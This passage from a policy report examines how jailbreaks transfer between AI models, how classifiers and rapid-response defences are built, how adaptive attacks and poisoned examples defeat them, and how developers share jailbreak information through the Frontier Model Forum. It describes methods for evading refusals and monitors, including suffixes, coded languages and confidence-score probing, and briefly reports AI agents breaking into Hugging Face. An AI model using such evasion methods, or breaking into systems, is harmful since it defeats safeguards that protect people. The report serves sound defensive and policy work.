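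$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot v - a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot v$$

A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its effect varied between models once the researchers accounted for the push. A suffix written for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another if the two requests had similar meanings.

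These figures describe suffixes moving between requests on a single model, so they are more about universality than transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. A larger push again raised the odds that a suffix would transfer from Llama to Qwen, by a factor of about 3.8 with other measures held constant. Almost no suffix transferred from Qwen to Llama, and nothing predicted which ones would.

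They also tried changing these properties on purpose. Rewording requests to bring them closer to the refusal direction made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Favouring a larger push during the search for suffixes raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1 percent. So the push seems to have a small causal effect. They did not test whether the new suffixes transferred better to other models.

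*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between attack success and average position along a refusal-related direction, but makes no causal claim either. Together, these studies suggest how the same text could get past two models that use different internal coordinates. Each model has its own refusal direction, and wording that makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one could move both models away from refusing.

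### Training on another model's answers

There is less evidence that models inherit jailbreaks from one another. Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's harmless answers. They found that this made the two models' representations more similar and jailbreaks more likely to transfer between them.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training models on a stronger model's answers, which was meant to make them safer, made them less safe. It suggests that a student model can pick up its teacher's hidden weaknesses and magnify them. But further training can damage a model's refusals even when the new material has nothing to do with safety, as the paper acknowledges, so a student that becomes easier to jailbreak hasn't necessarily inherited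 its teacher's particular jailbreaks. To show that it had, researchers would have to find that prompts that break the teacher also break the student more often than prompts that break unrelated models do.

### Why transfer fails

Even if two models are very similar inside, one company's classifier can stop a jailbreak that works on the other's product. In a made-up example, 100 jailbreaks succeed against company A's product, and 60 of them would get past the refusal training of company B's model. If B also has a classifier that stops 95 percent of those 60, only three succeed. But if A has a similar classifier, all 100 have already got past it, so B's might stop only half of the 60 and let 30 through. Jailbreaks found on well-defended products could therefore transfer better, even if the underlying models are no more alike.

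Classifiers also differ in what they examine. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that detect cyber misuse from the model's activations (its internal representations). A jailbreak that disguises its wording well enough to fool a classifier that reads text might not fool one of these. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that a weaker monitoring model may miss an exchange between an attacker and a capable model if they converse in a language or code the monitor can't read. That jailbreak would fail against a competitor whose monitor can read the language or code, or whose main model can't.

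Defences also vary by subject. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), reported in December 2025 that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful requests to the same model took about ten minutes. The institute explains that companies design some monitors for a single category of misuse, and that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A jailbreak that gets malware from company A's model may therefore have overcome only the model's refusal training, and could fail at a company that also monitors for malware.

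The gap between providers was nearly as large. For recent models from different companies, Davies put the time at about 30 minutes for some and five hours for others. The institute's report compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

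According to the institute, the cause is again mostly investment in defences rather than capability. Across the models in a public contest, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). So a developer can't assume that its model will resist a jailbreak just because the jailbreak was found on a less capable model.

Like FAR.AI's prices, these times measure how hard a model is to break rather than how well attacks transfer. They are a rough guide to changes over time, since attackers improve too. By 2026, OpenAI's cyber defences appear to have become about as hard to break as the best biological ones were a year earlier. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated them, but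 the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in its leaderboard tests, which covered the model together with any classifiers on its interface. The two sets of tests used different prompts and standards, but the contrast suggests that much of Sol's protection came from classifiers.

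Companies also patch the jailbreaks they know about. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company checks the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. An old jailbreak can therefore stop working on the successor to the model it was developed on, but still work on a competitor's model if the competitor never heard of it.

### Which discoveries matter most to another developer

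A jailbreak that gets past both refusal training and a classifier in a heavily defended area, such as biological misuse, is probably the most important kind to share. Competitors with similar defences would otherwise have to find it themselves, and an attacker who obtained it could save hours of skilled work. It matters less to a company whose model can already be jailbroken in ten minutes with public attacks, because it has more urgent problems to fix.

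A prompt that works on nine of ten tries is also a better candidate for sharing than one that worked once, because an attack's strength on the source model helps predict its success on the target. Attacks that depend on one model's internals can usually wait, as can image attacks on systems with a separate image component. But if another company has built its product on the same base model, developers should tell that company even about attacks that would not work on other models, because soft prompts transferred readily between versions of a single model.

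A developer can easily overlook jailbreaks that its classifier blocked, because they caused no harm on its own product, but they could still work on a competitor's product that has no such classifier. The developer may not know which competitors are exposed, since it can't see what their classifiers cover.

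## What can be passed on that helps defenders more than attackers?

A developer can sometimes use a single shared example of a jailbreak to defend against most attacks that use the same technique, but a thief could use that example as a working attack. Some kinds of material give defenders much of the same benefit with less risk.

### From a few examples to a defence

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of relying on one defence to resist every attack.

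The researchers tried this with six published attack techniques on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. For each technique, the defender saw as little as one successful prompt. A language model summarised how the prompt worked and wrote up to 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained a safety classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless prompts. The retrained classifier worked better than the four other defences they tested, which included automatically written text filters.

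Retraining with one example of each technique cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6 percent on average. It cut the success rate of modified versions missing from the training data, such as the same attack in a different code, by 93.6 percent. So of 1,000 attacks that would have worked before, roughly 4 would still succeed if attackers kept to the original technique, and roughly 64 if they modified it.

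Without the variants, the retrained classifier still let through an average of 12 percent of attacks, compared with about 1.3 percent when it had 1,000 attempted variants per technique. A company that receives one good example from a competitor can therefore produce most of its training data itself.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. A company whose customers ask different kinds of questions might see more false alarms.

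Anthropic lists rapid response among the safeguards in its AI Safety Level 3 deployment standard. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar system at Sangfor Technologies, which supplies a safety classifier to customers such as banks. Each update has four steps:

1. Staff confirm a new technique, describe it and collect at least 30 examples (about two hours of work).
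2. Language models work out the technique's rules from the examples and apply them to requests from Sangfor's own files. This produces about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless (five hours).
3. A checking system removes faulty samples and runs the current classifier eight times on each of the others. It keeps every sample that the classifier got wrong at least once or judged with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones (three hours).
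4. Sangfor retrains the classifier (six hours) and deploys it if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs another round of training. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours to do this by hand. Ming and colleagues report that between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models generating the training samples handled poorly. It also can't yet learn from attacks that span a whole conversation, such as Crescendo.

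These are Sangfor's own results, and some of the 15 threats were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. But the updated classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that were not used to train it, so it hadn't just memorised Sangfor's customers' traffic.

The role-play results show why the harmless samples matter. Sangfor's original classifier already caught 97 percent of role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play. The updated classifier caught 98 percent of the jailbreaks and blocked less than 2 percent of the harmless prompts. If a developer sends a competitor only the attacks, the competitor has to find suitable harmless prompts itself.

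### What a developer can't learn from its own traffic

Developers can keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks without anyone's help. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent at a stricter limit on false alarms.

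This works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless request, the next round of training repeats the mistake. An example from another company would help most then.

Another approach is to look for unusual prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects inputs unlike its training data. Ming and colleagues tested it on six of Sangfor's threats and found that it never reacted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. Sangfor often learns about such gaps from its customers.

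The value of a shared jailbreak example depends on what the recipient has already seen. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that type. The classifier did almost perfectly on three types of privilege escalation, partly because its training data still contained closely related types. One example from an unfamiliar family may therefore help a recipient more than dozens from a family its classifier already handles.

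### Attackers who adapt

Peng and colleagues chose their modified attacks in advance. They didn't test attackers who know how the defence works and keep changing the attack until it succeeds, and they acknowledge that such attackers might bypass the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran this kind of test on 12 published defences. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally let almost no attacks through, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Three relied on training against known attacks, much as a company would with examples from a competitor. Adaptive jailbreaks beat one of these, Circuit Breakers, 100 percent of the time. Against another, which guards against prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adaptive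 attacks 96 percent.

These tests were deliberately hard on the defences. The automated attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking a separate classifier could see its confidence score after each attempt, which ordinary chatbot users can't. The defences also stayed fixed, whereas a developer using rapid response would keep retraining them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) likewise found that adaptive jailbreaks got past two fixed defences, and argues for defences that learn from the attacks they face.

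A defence built from shared examples of an attack will probably stop people who copy it, but may only delay those who can rework it. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of classifiers in general, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Changing a defence's design may work for longer than training it on more examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found two families of attack that got past its earlier classifiers. One scattered a harmful request among harmless text, and the other disguised the model's answer. Because the earlier system judged requests and answers separately, Anthropic built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Paid testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. That is about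 half the rate, though two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison.

Testers who could adapt their attacks spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifier. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, and the classifier flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic. But paid testers had also found no such jailbreak for an intermediate version, and expert testers outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

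### How much time sharing could save

The following example uses invented numbers. Company A finds a technique on day 0. Company B would find it by itself on day 20 and company C on day 45, and each needs five days to make a fix. On their own, B is exposed for 25 days and C for 50. If A tells both on day 1, each is exposed for 6 days. If the technique works on both companies' models, sharing saves

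$$(25 - 6) + (50 - 6) = 63 \text{ days}$$

With a 30 percent chance of transfer to each company, the expected saving is $0.3 \times 63$, or about 19 days of exposure.

The result depends on what A sends and when. Suppose B's and C's testers need five extra days to rebuild the attack if A sends only a description, and a ready-made fix from A would cut their repair time from five days to two.

| What A does | Expected days of exposure saved |
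|---|---|
| Sends the full prompt on day 1 | 19 |
| Sends the full prompt and a fix on day 1 | 21 |
| Sends only a description on day 1 | 16 |
| Sends the full prompt on day 19 | 8 |

In this example, a description sent at once saves twice as much as a full prompt held for 18 more days by A's managers and lawyers. But the description may save nothing if B's and C's testers can't rebuild the attack from it.

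The example also counts every day of exposure equally, but even six days could be too long if one answer were enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges with a model, because the developer then has time to notice and react.

Adding up each company's days also overstates the benefit of telling only some companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try several others. If the technique works on both B and C but A tells only B, an attacker can use C until day 50.

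### The danger in the material

An information hazard is the risk that true information causes harm because of who learns it. The Frontier Model Forum says this risk makes some of the resources it plans to share too sensitive to publish. With jailbreaks, the hazard can come from the prompt, the model's answers or the collection that holds them.

A person with no technical skill can paste a full jailbreak prompt into a chatbot, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful one before the developer has patched the model. Patching the model reduces the danger, though an attacker might still adapt the prompt.

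Fixing a model doesn't make the harmful answers it has already given safer to share. If it gave correct instructions for making a chemical weapon, a copy in an email or a shared folder is still dangerous after the fix. When Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak to SpaceXAI, he redacted the evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building such a weapon.

Repositories concentrate the risk, because a thief who broke into one could get hundreds of prompts at once, perhaps with notes on which models each had worked on. If several companies can reach the repository, the thief has several ways in, and its security depends on the most careless company.

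Sharing a jailbreak prompt with the developer of an open-weight model creates one more place from which the prompt could leak. The immediate benefit is small, because the developer can use it only to improve the next release.

The invented example gives a sense of how small a leak risk could outweigh the benefit. Suppose one criminal group knows the technique at first, and a leak would teach it to nine more. B and C have fixed the problem by day 6, but company D has released an open-weight model, which also has a 30 percent chance of being vulnerable. Over a year, the leak would add

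$$9 \times 365 \times 0.3 \approx 986$$

days of exposure, counting one for each extra group on each day. Sharing with B and C saves about 19 days of exposure to one group. A leak with a probability of about 2 percent would cancel that out.

A leak would pose little risk if the technique were already circulating on public forums, because almost nobody would learn it from the leak. The risk would also be small if no unpatched model were vulnerable.

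Shared material can also damage the recipient's defences. Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that attackers can make a rapid-response system's classifier block harmless requests or miss real attacks by planting a few doctored examples in the system. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, partly to guard against this. Company B would need a similar check on a repository from Company A, because B can't easily tell where each prompt came from.

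### Comparing what A could send

The table compares the main kinds of material. The ratings are rough judgements, and the danger of each kind also depends on the subject. For example, a prompt that produces rude jokes needs much less protection than one that produces malware.

| Material | Value to a defender | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that names only the area | Low, but it tells B where to search its logs | Low, though it hints at where to look |
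| A description of the technique | High if B's testers can rebuild the attack | Moderate, since skilled attackers can rebuild it too |
| A full prompt | High, since one example may be enough to retrain a classifier | High until developers patch it, and longer on open-weight models |
| The harmful answers | Low, since B rarely needs them to build a defence | Very high for weapons, and no patch helps |
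| A repository of prompts | Very high if it covers many families of attack | Very high |
| Harmless prompts in the same style | High for avoiding false alarms | Low, though they show what the disguise looks like |
| A trained classifier | High if it fits B's system | Moderate, since attackers can practise against it |
| A change of design | High, but B needs time to build it | Low |

Developers have the strongest reason to withhold harmful answers, which are among the most dangerous items to share and among the least useful to a defender. By contrast, a design change such as Anthropic's combined classifier, which Anthropic has published openly, can help a competitor block attacks that neither company has seen yet.

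Choosing between a description and a full prompt is harder. A description is probably enough for a company with experienced testers and weeks to spare. A full prompt makes more sense if attackers are already using the technique, because they have it anyway and B needs to act quickly.

### Reducing the danger

A jailbreak report usually contains the wording that gets past the safeguards, the harmful request and the model's answer. A developer can redact the request and the answer and still send what the recipient needs. Sangfor's system, for instance, takes only the technique from its examples and then applies it to requests from the company's own files.

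Piet and colleagues built a monitoring method that makes a similar separation. It splits a suspicious prompt into the possible jailbreak and the harmful request, combines the possible jailbreak with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. B could test a redacted jailbreak on its own model in the same way.

B may need examples of harmful answers to train a classifier that reads the model's output, but it can produce those itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic data generated from written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. Companies could share such rules without sharing any harmful answers.

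Redaction does less to protect the technique. If the jailbreak is universal, an attacker who steals the redacted version can add any request to it. A narrow jailbreak may be much less effective without its original request, but B may then be unable to test it properly.

A developer could share its retrained classifier or filter without revealing the jailbreak prompt. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. In such cases, weaker developers may need help building defences more than they need reports of new attacks.

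But a fix can reveal part of the attack. A text filter shows exactly what it blocks, and the training data for a classifier may contain hundreds of variants of the jailbreak. An attacker who has only the classifier can still try prompts on a private copy until one gets through, without A or B noticing. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated attackers who could see a classifier's confidence score beat three of the four classifiers more than 90 percent of the time. If A's classifier leaked from B, A's product could become easier to attack.

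A classifier may also work poorly in another company's system. One that reads a model's internal representations won't fit a competitor's model. The receiving company would have to check any other kind for false alarms on its own traffic.

**Need-to-know groups.** The simplest way to prevent a leak is to give the material to fewer people. Company A could send a full prompt only to a few named engineers at each affected company and give everyone else the description. The group must include someone who can change the safeguards.

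**Handling labels.** Labels tell recipients how far they may pass something on. Many computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main labels:

- RED material is only for the individuals who receive it.
- AMBER material may go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
- GREEN material may circulate within the wider security community, but not publicly.
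- CLEAR material has no limits on sharing.

Under this system, company A might label a full prompt AMBER+STRICT, a description of the technique GREEN and a general design lesson CLEAR. RED would suit a sensitive warning but might be too strict for a prompt that B wants to use in training, since other staff would need access to the training data. The protocol works only if recipients respect it, and it won't stop someone who steals the material. Labels also don't settle how else B may use the material, such as whether it can use a competitor's jailbreaks in its advertising, so companies need separate rules on permitted use.

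Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation securely host shared datasets so that companies can train classifiers on them. If the host also ran the training or testing itself, the companies wouldn't need to download the prompts. For example, a developer could let the host run a thousand jailbreaks against its model and receive only a list of the jailbreak families that succeeded.

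That would leave fewer copies to steal, but it would make the host a more attractive target. B's engineers would also find it harder to work out why an attack succeeded without reading it. The host could release individual prompts for the most serious failures, which would expose far less than sharing the whole collection.

### Secrecy and publication

All of these measures keep information within a small group, which leaves developers outside it vulnerable and prevents independent researchers from checking whether the companies' fixes work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that broad confidentiality agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public and leave policymakers unsure how serious the problem is. They propose publishing statistics on how many jailbreaks testers find in each model and how long developers take to fix them, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

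Nasr and colleagues make a stronger case for publication. They accept that people could misuse their attack methods, but think withholding them is more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Their results support this, since most of the 12 defences had looked nearly perfect until tested with stronger attacks.

Their automated attack also beat one prompt-injection defence, MELON, 76 percent of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the defence secret helped in this case, but not enough to rely on.

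But most of the broken defences came from academic papers, so publishing the attacks put few users at risk. Publishing a working jailbreak for a popular chatbot is riskier, because people could use it the same day. The benefit of publishing a general attack method also doesn't depend on releasing every prompt it produces.

The argument for secrecy is weak when a technique is already public, because withholding it mainly keeps it from other defenders. FAR.AI says that anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a simple web search. Piet and colleagues similarly released their dataset because they judged that giving researchers jailbreak techniques already known to the public would do more good than harm.

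For a new technique, the best compromise is usually to publish a general description after the fix, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. FAR.AI did something similar when it published its classes of attack but withheld some individual attacks.

Waiting for a fix doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models. A developer that finds a new jailbreak for one has to judge how soon attackers would find it anyway. If they are likely to find it within weeks, keeping it secret for long protects few people and leaves other developers less time to prepare. If the technique took an expert months to find and gets the model to help with biological weapons, the developer has good reason to keep the details private indefinitely.

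## What do AI developers tell each other about jailbreaks, and through which channels?

The first well-known warnings between AI developers came in 2024, when Anthropic and Microsoft each told other developers about a new jailbreak before publishing it. Since March 2025, six large developers have also had a confidential arrangement for sharing jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), though they have revealed little about how they use it.

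### Warnings before publication

In April 2024, Anthropic published its research on many-shot jailbreaking, a family of attacks that use very long prompts. The attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude 2 and on other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic said it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially shared details with researchers at universities and competing companies. In its announcement, it didn't name them or say how much notice they had. It described some of its own countermeasures, including one that cut the attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent in a test, but didn't say what the other companies did.

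On 26 June 2024, Microsoft published a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, which works over several messages. In tests that April and May, it had worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Microsoft said it had shared the findings with other AI providers through responsible disclosure, which means telling the affected companies privately before publishing. It had also added protection to the models it hosts for customers. The other companies had at most about twelve weeks' notice, since the tests began in April. Microsoft didn't report how each company responded.

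In both cases, the company's own researchers had found the attack and wanted to publish it, which gave the company a reason to warn competitors and a deadline for doing so. A company that spots a jailbreak in its users' conversations usually has no plan to publish it. It can patch its own model and tell nobody, and outsiders would probably never find out. The two warnings are therefore weak evidence of how developers treat the jailbreaks they observe in use.

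A company can send direct warnings to anyone, whereas the FMF only covers its members, which do not include Mistral or Cohere.

### Testing each other's models

Developers can also look for weaknesses in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's testers, so the results reflect the models' training more than the finished products.

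OpenAI found that the two Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it had since released, was better at resisting misuse. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so Anthropic's findings probably had little to do with the improvement.

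Cross-testing avoids two of the problems with sending jailbreaks. The tester has permission to attack the competitor's model and finds out immediately whether an attack transfers. A company could take every jailbreak it had observed on its own product, try it on the other company's model, and report only the ones that worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since negotiated a more formal version. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company could test the other's commercially available models through its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. Neither company would keep the other's data. If that includes the testers' prompts, the tested company could not check its logs to see how an attack worked and would have to rely on what the testers told it.

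It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic ever signed their deal to stress-test each other's AI. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026), reports only that they came close. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, they may or may not have finished the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

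The proposed deal also excludes unreleased models, so each company's testers would start looking for jailbreaks only once attackers could do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would give developers time to fix jailbreaks before anybody could use them, but would also show competitors their products before launch.

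### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Part of its mandate was to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" about AI safety among companies, governments and others (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic Launch Frontier Model Forum to Promote Safe AI*). To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models), show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to take part in the FMF's work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

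In October 2023, the members of the Frontier Model Forum did not yet have a formal way to warn each other about jailbreaks. In a joint post that month, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the four founders recalled a pledge they had made at the White House to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The pledge covered reports from outsiders to a company, not from one company to another.

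The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) arranged some early notifications case by case. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes briefings based on members' publications, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. The FMF helped notify researchers at the other member companies. Like the direct warnings of 2024, these notifications all concerned material that a member published. The announcement doesn't identify the jailbreaks, so many-shot jailbreaking may or may not have been among them, and it doesn't give the date of any notification.

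The formal agreement came on 28 March 2025, twenty months after the FMF's launch, and all the FMF's member companies signed it. The FMF had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protections it needed.

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
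- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about the people responsible, their methods and technical signs of their activity.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks.

One incident can produce information in all three categories. Suppose a user jailbreaks company A's model and gets it to plan an attack on a water utility's network. The prompt reveals a vulnerability, and the user's account details could help another company recognise the same person. The model's answer may also show that it is better at planning such attacks than company A had realised.

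The FMF describes the agreement as narrow, aimed at major risks to public safety and national security, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats. A universal jailbreak would almost certainly qualify, because anyone could use it to ask about these subjects. A jailbreak that only gets help with writing fraudulent emails may not, even if it works on every member's model. The FMF has a reason to exclude such cases, because it wants to involve the teams that work on the most serious risks without overloading them with minor reports. But if members apply the limit strictly, they could miss a technique that first appears in fraud and later turns out to work for malware.

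### What members may do with a shared jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses. The table adds an invented example of each, in which company B has received a jailbreak from company A.

| Permitted use | What B could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the attackers and look for signs of them |
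| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that teach its model to refuse the attack |
| Incident response | Plan in advance what to do if the attack appears |
| Model evaluations | Add the attack to its automated tests |
| Safeguards | Improve a classifier so that it blocks the attack |
| Safety research | Study why the attack works |
| Safety guidance development | Correct an internal policy that left the gap |
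| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag similar prompts in live traffic |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the weakness and fix it |

These uses cover everything that B would need for a rapid response of the kind that Peng and colleagues tested.

Under the conditions attached to these uses, B may use the information to fill known safety gaps in its model, but not to make the model more capable in general. If A sends a thousand prompts about hacking, B can't use them to make its model better at hacking. None of the nine uses covers advertising, so B couldn't advertise that its model resists an attack that broke A's. Without a rule like this, A would have a reason not to share its embarrassing failures.

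The list is less clear about whether B may try A's jailbreak on a third company's model to see who else needs a warning. Its permission for vulnerability assessments applies only to the recipient's own systems, but its permission for model evaluations has no such limit.

The list also allows B to act on a shared jailbreak, but the FMF doesn't describe any duty to test it, fix the problem or tell A the result. Without a reply, A can't learn which of its jailbreaks transfer, and would have little basis for choosing what to send next.

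### What members have shared

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, covers the first year of sharing. Members exchanged information in all three categories, including vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The FMF says this supported their efforts to make their models safer. In the May issue brief, it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements across member companies, but it didn't describe any.

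The exchange has also helped the FMF produce shared resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, someone asking how a piece of malware spreads might be a criminal or might be trying to stop it. The FMF mentions documents on good practice for models' answers and datasets for testing models. These could make jailbreak reports more useful, because companies that disagree about which requests a model should answer will also disagree about whether a given prompt is a jailbreak.

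In June 2026, the FMF's executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He confirmed that all six members had joined the agreement, which he described as voluntary, but gave no new results. He mostly asked policymakers to make the existing exchange easier. He wanted clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. He also recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, and sharing information that recipients can act on instead of maximising the volume.

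In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s publications list had no later update on the exchange. The FMF has since released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help members decide which ones to warn about.

The FMF hasn't said publicly, in the progress update or elsewhere, how many jailbreaks members have shared. A repository might contain ten thousand prompts that only one company has seen, or fifty copied from public forums, many of which members' classifiers probably block already. We also don't know whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two supply most of the material. Because attacks on well-defended models transfer best, the exchange would be much less useful if the companies with such models contributed little.

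The FMF hasn't published how quickly information moves between members either. If company A collects jailbreaks for six months and sends them in one batch, company B can use them to test its next model, but they will do little to stop an attacker who is trying the same prompt on both companies' chatbots this week. The word "repositories" suggests that members share at least some jailbreaks in batches. The FMF describes information sharing in general as ongoing and treats responding to a live incident as a separate task, led by the affected developer.

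The FMF also has not said what members fixed, so an improvement could be anything from a new test question to a redesigned classifier. No member has published evidence that sharing caused an improvement. To show this, a company would have to report that a jailbreak from another member worked on its own model, that it had not known about the technique, and that the attack failed after a fix.

It is also unclear whether members ever have to share. The FMF describes a voluntary agreement that "enables" its signatories to share information, which sounds more like permission than a duty. But "voluntary" may only mean that companies choose whether to sign, and the agreement could still oblige those that do to share. The FMF doesn't list the agreement among its publications, so outsiders can't check.

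Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a jailbreak would defeat the purpose of sharing it confidentially, and naming the company whose model failed could discourage it from reporting the next one. But the FMF could publish how many jailbreaks its members shared in a year, the typical delay in sharing them, and the proportion that worked on another member's model. The FMF is also supported by the industry and is reporting on its own members' work. Its statement that they shared repositories is specific enough to be credible, since six companies would know if it were false. Its claim about concrete improvements is harder to assess because the FMF gives no examples.

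### Sharing information about copying

The public knows more about how FMF members cooperate against competitors who copy their models. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to detect attempts to train copies of their models (adversarial distillation). The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

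The companies want to detect attempts to copy their models, identify who is behind them and stop them. They can look for accounts that request unusually large amounts of data. A single company might see only part of the operation if the same people also collect answers from its competitors. Account details are therefore especially useful to share, as they would be for finding a jailbreaker who moves from one chatbot to another.

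The members have a stronger shared interest in preventing copying than in sharing jailbreaks. One of the newspaper's sources said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. If OpenAI helps Anthropic stop a Chinese developer from copying Claude, it also helps keep a cheaper competitor out of its own market. OpenAI benefits less directly from sending Anthropic a jailbreak, which makes a rival's product safer.

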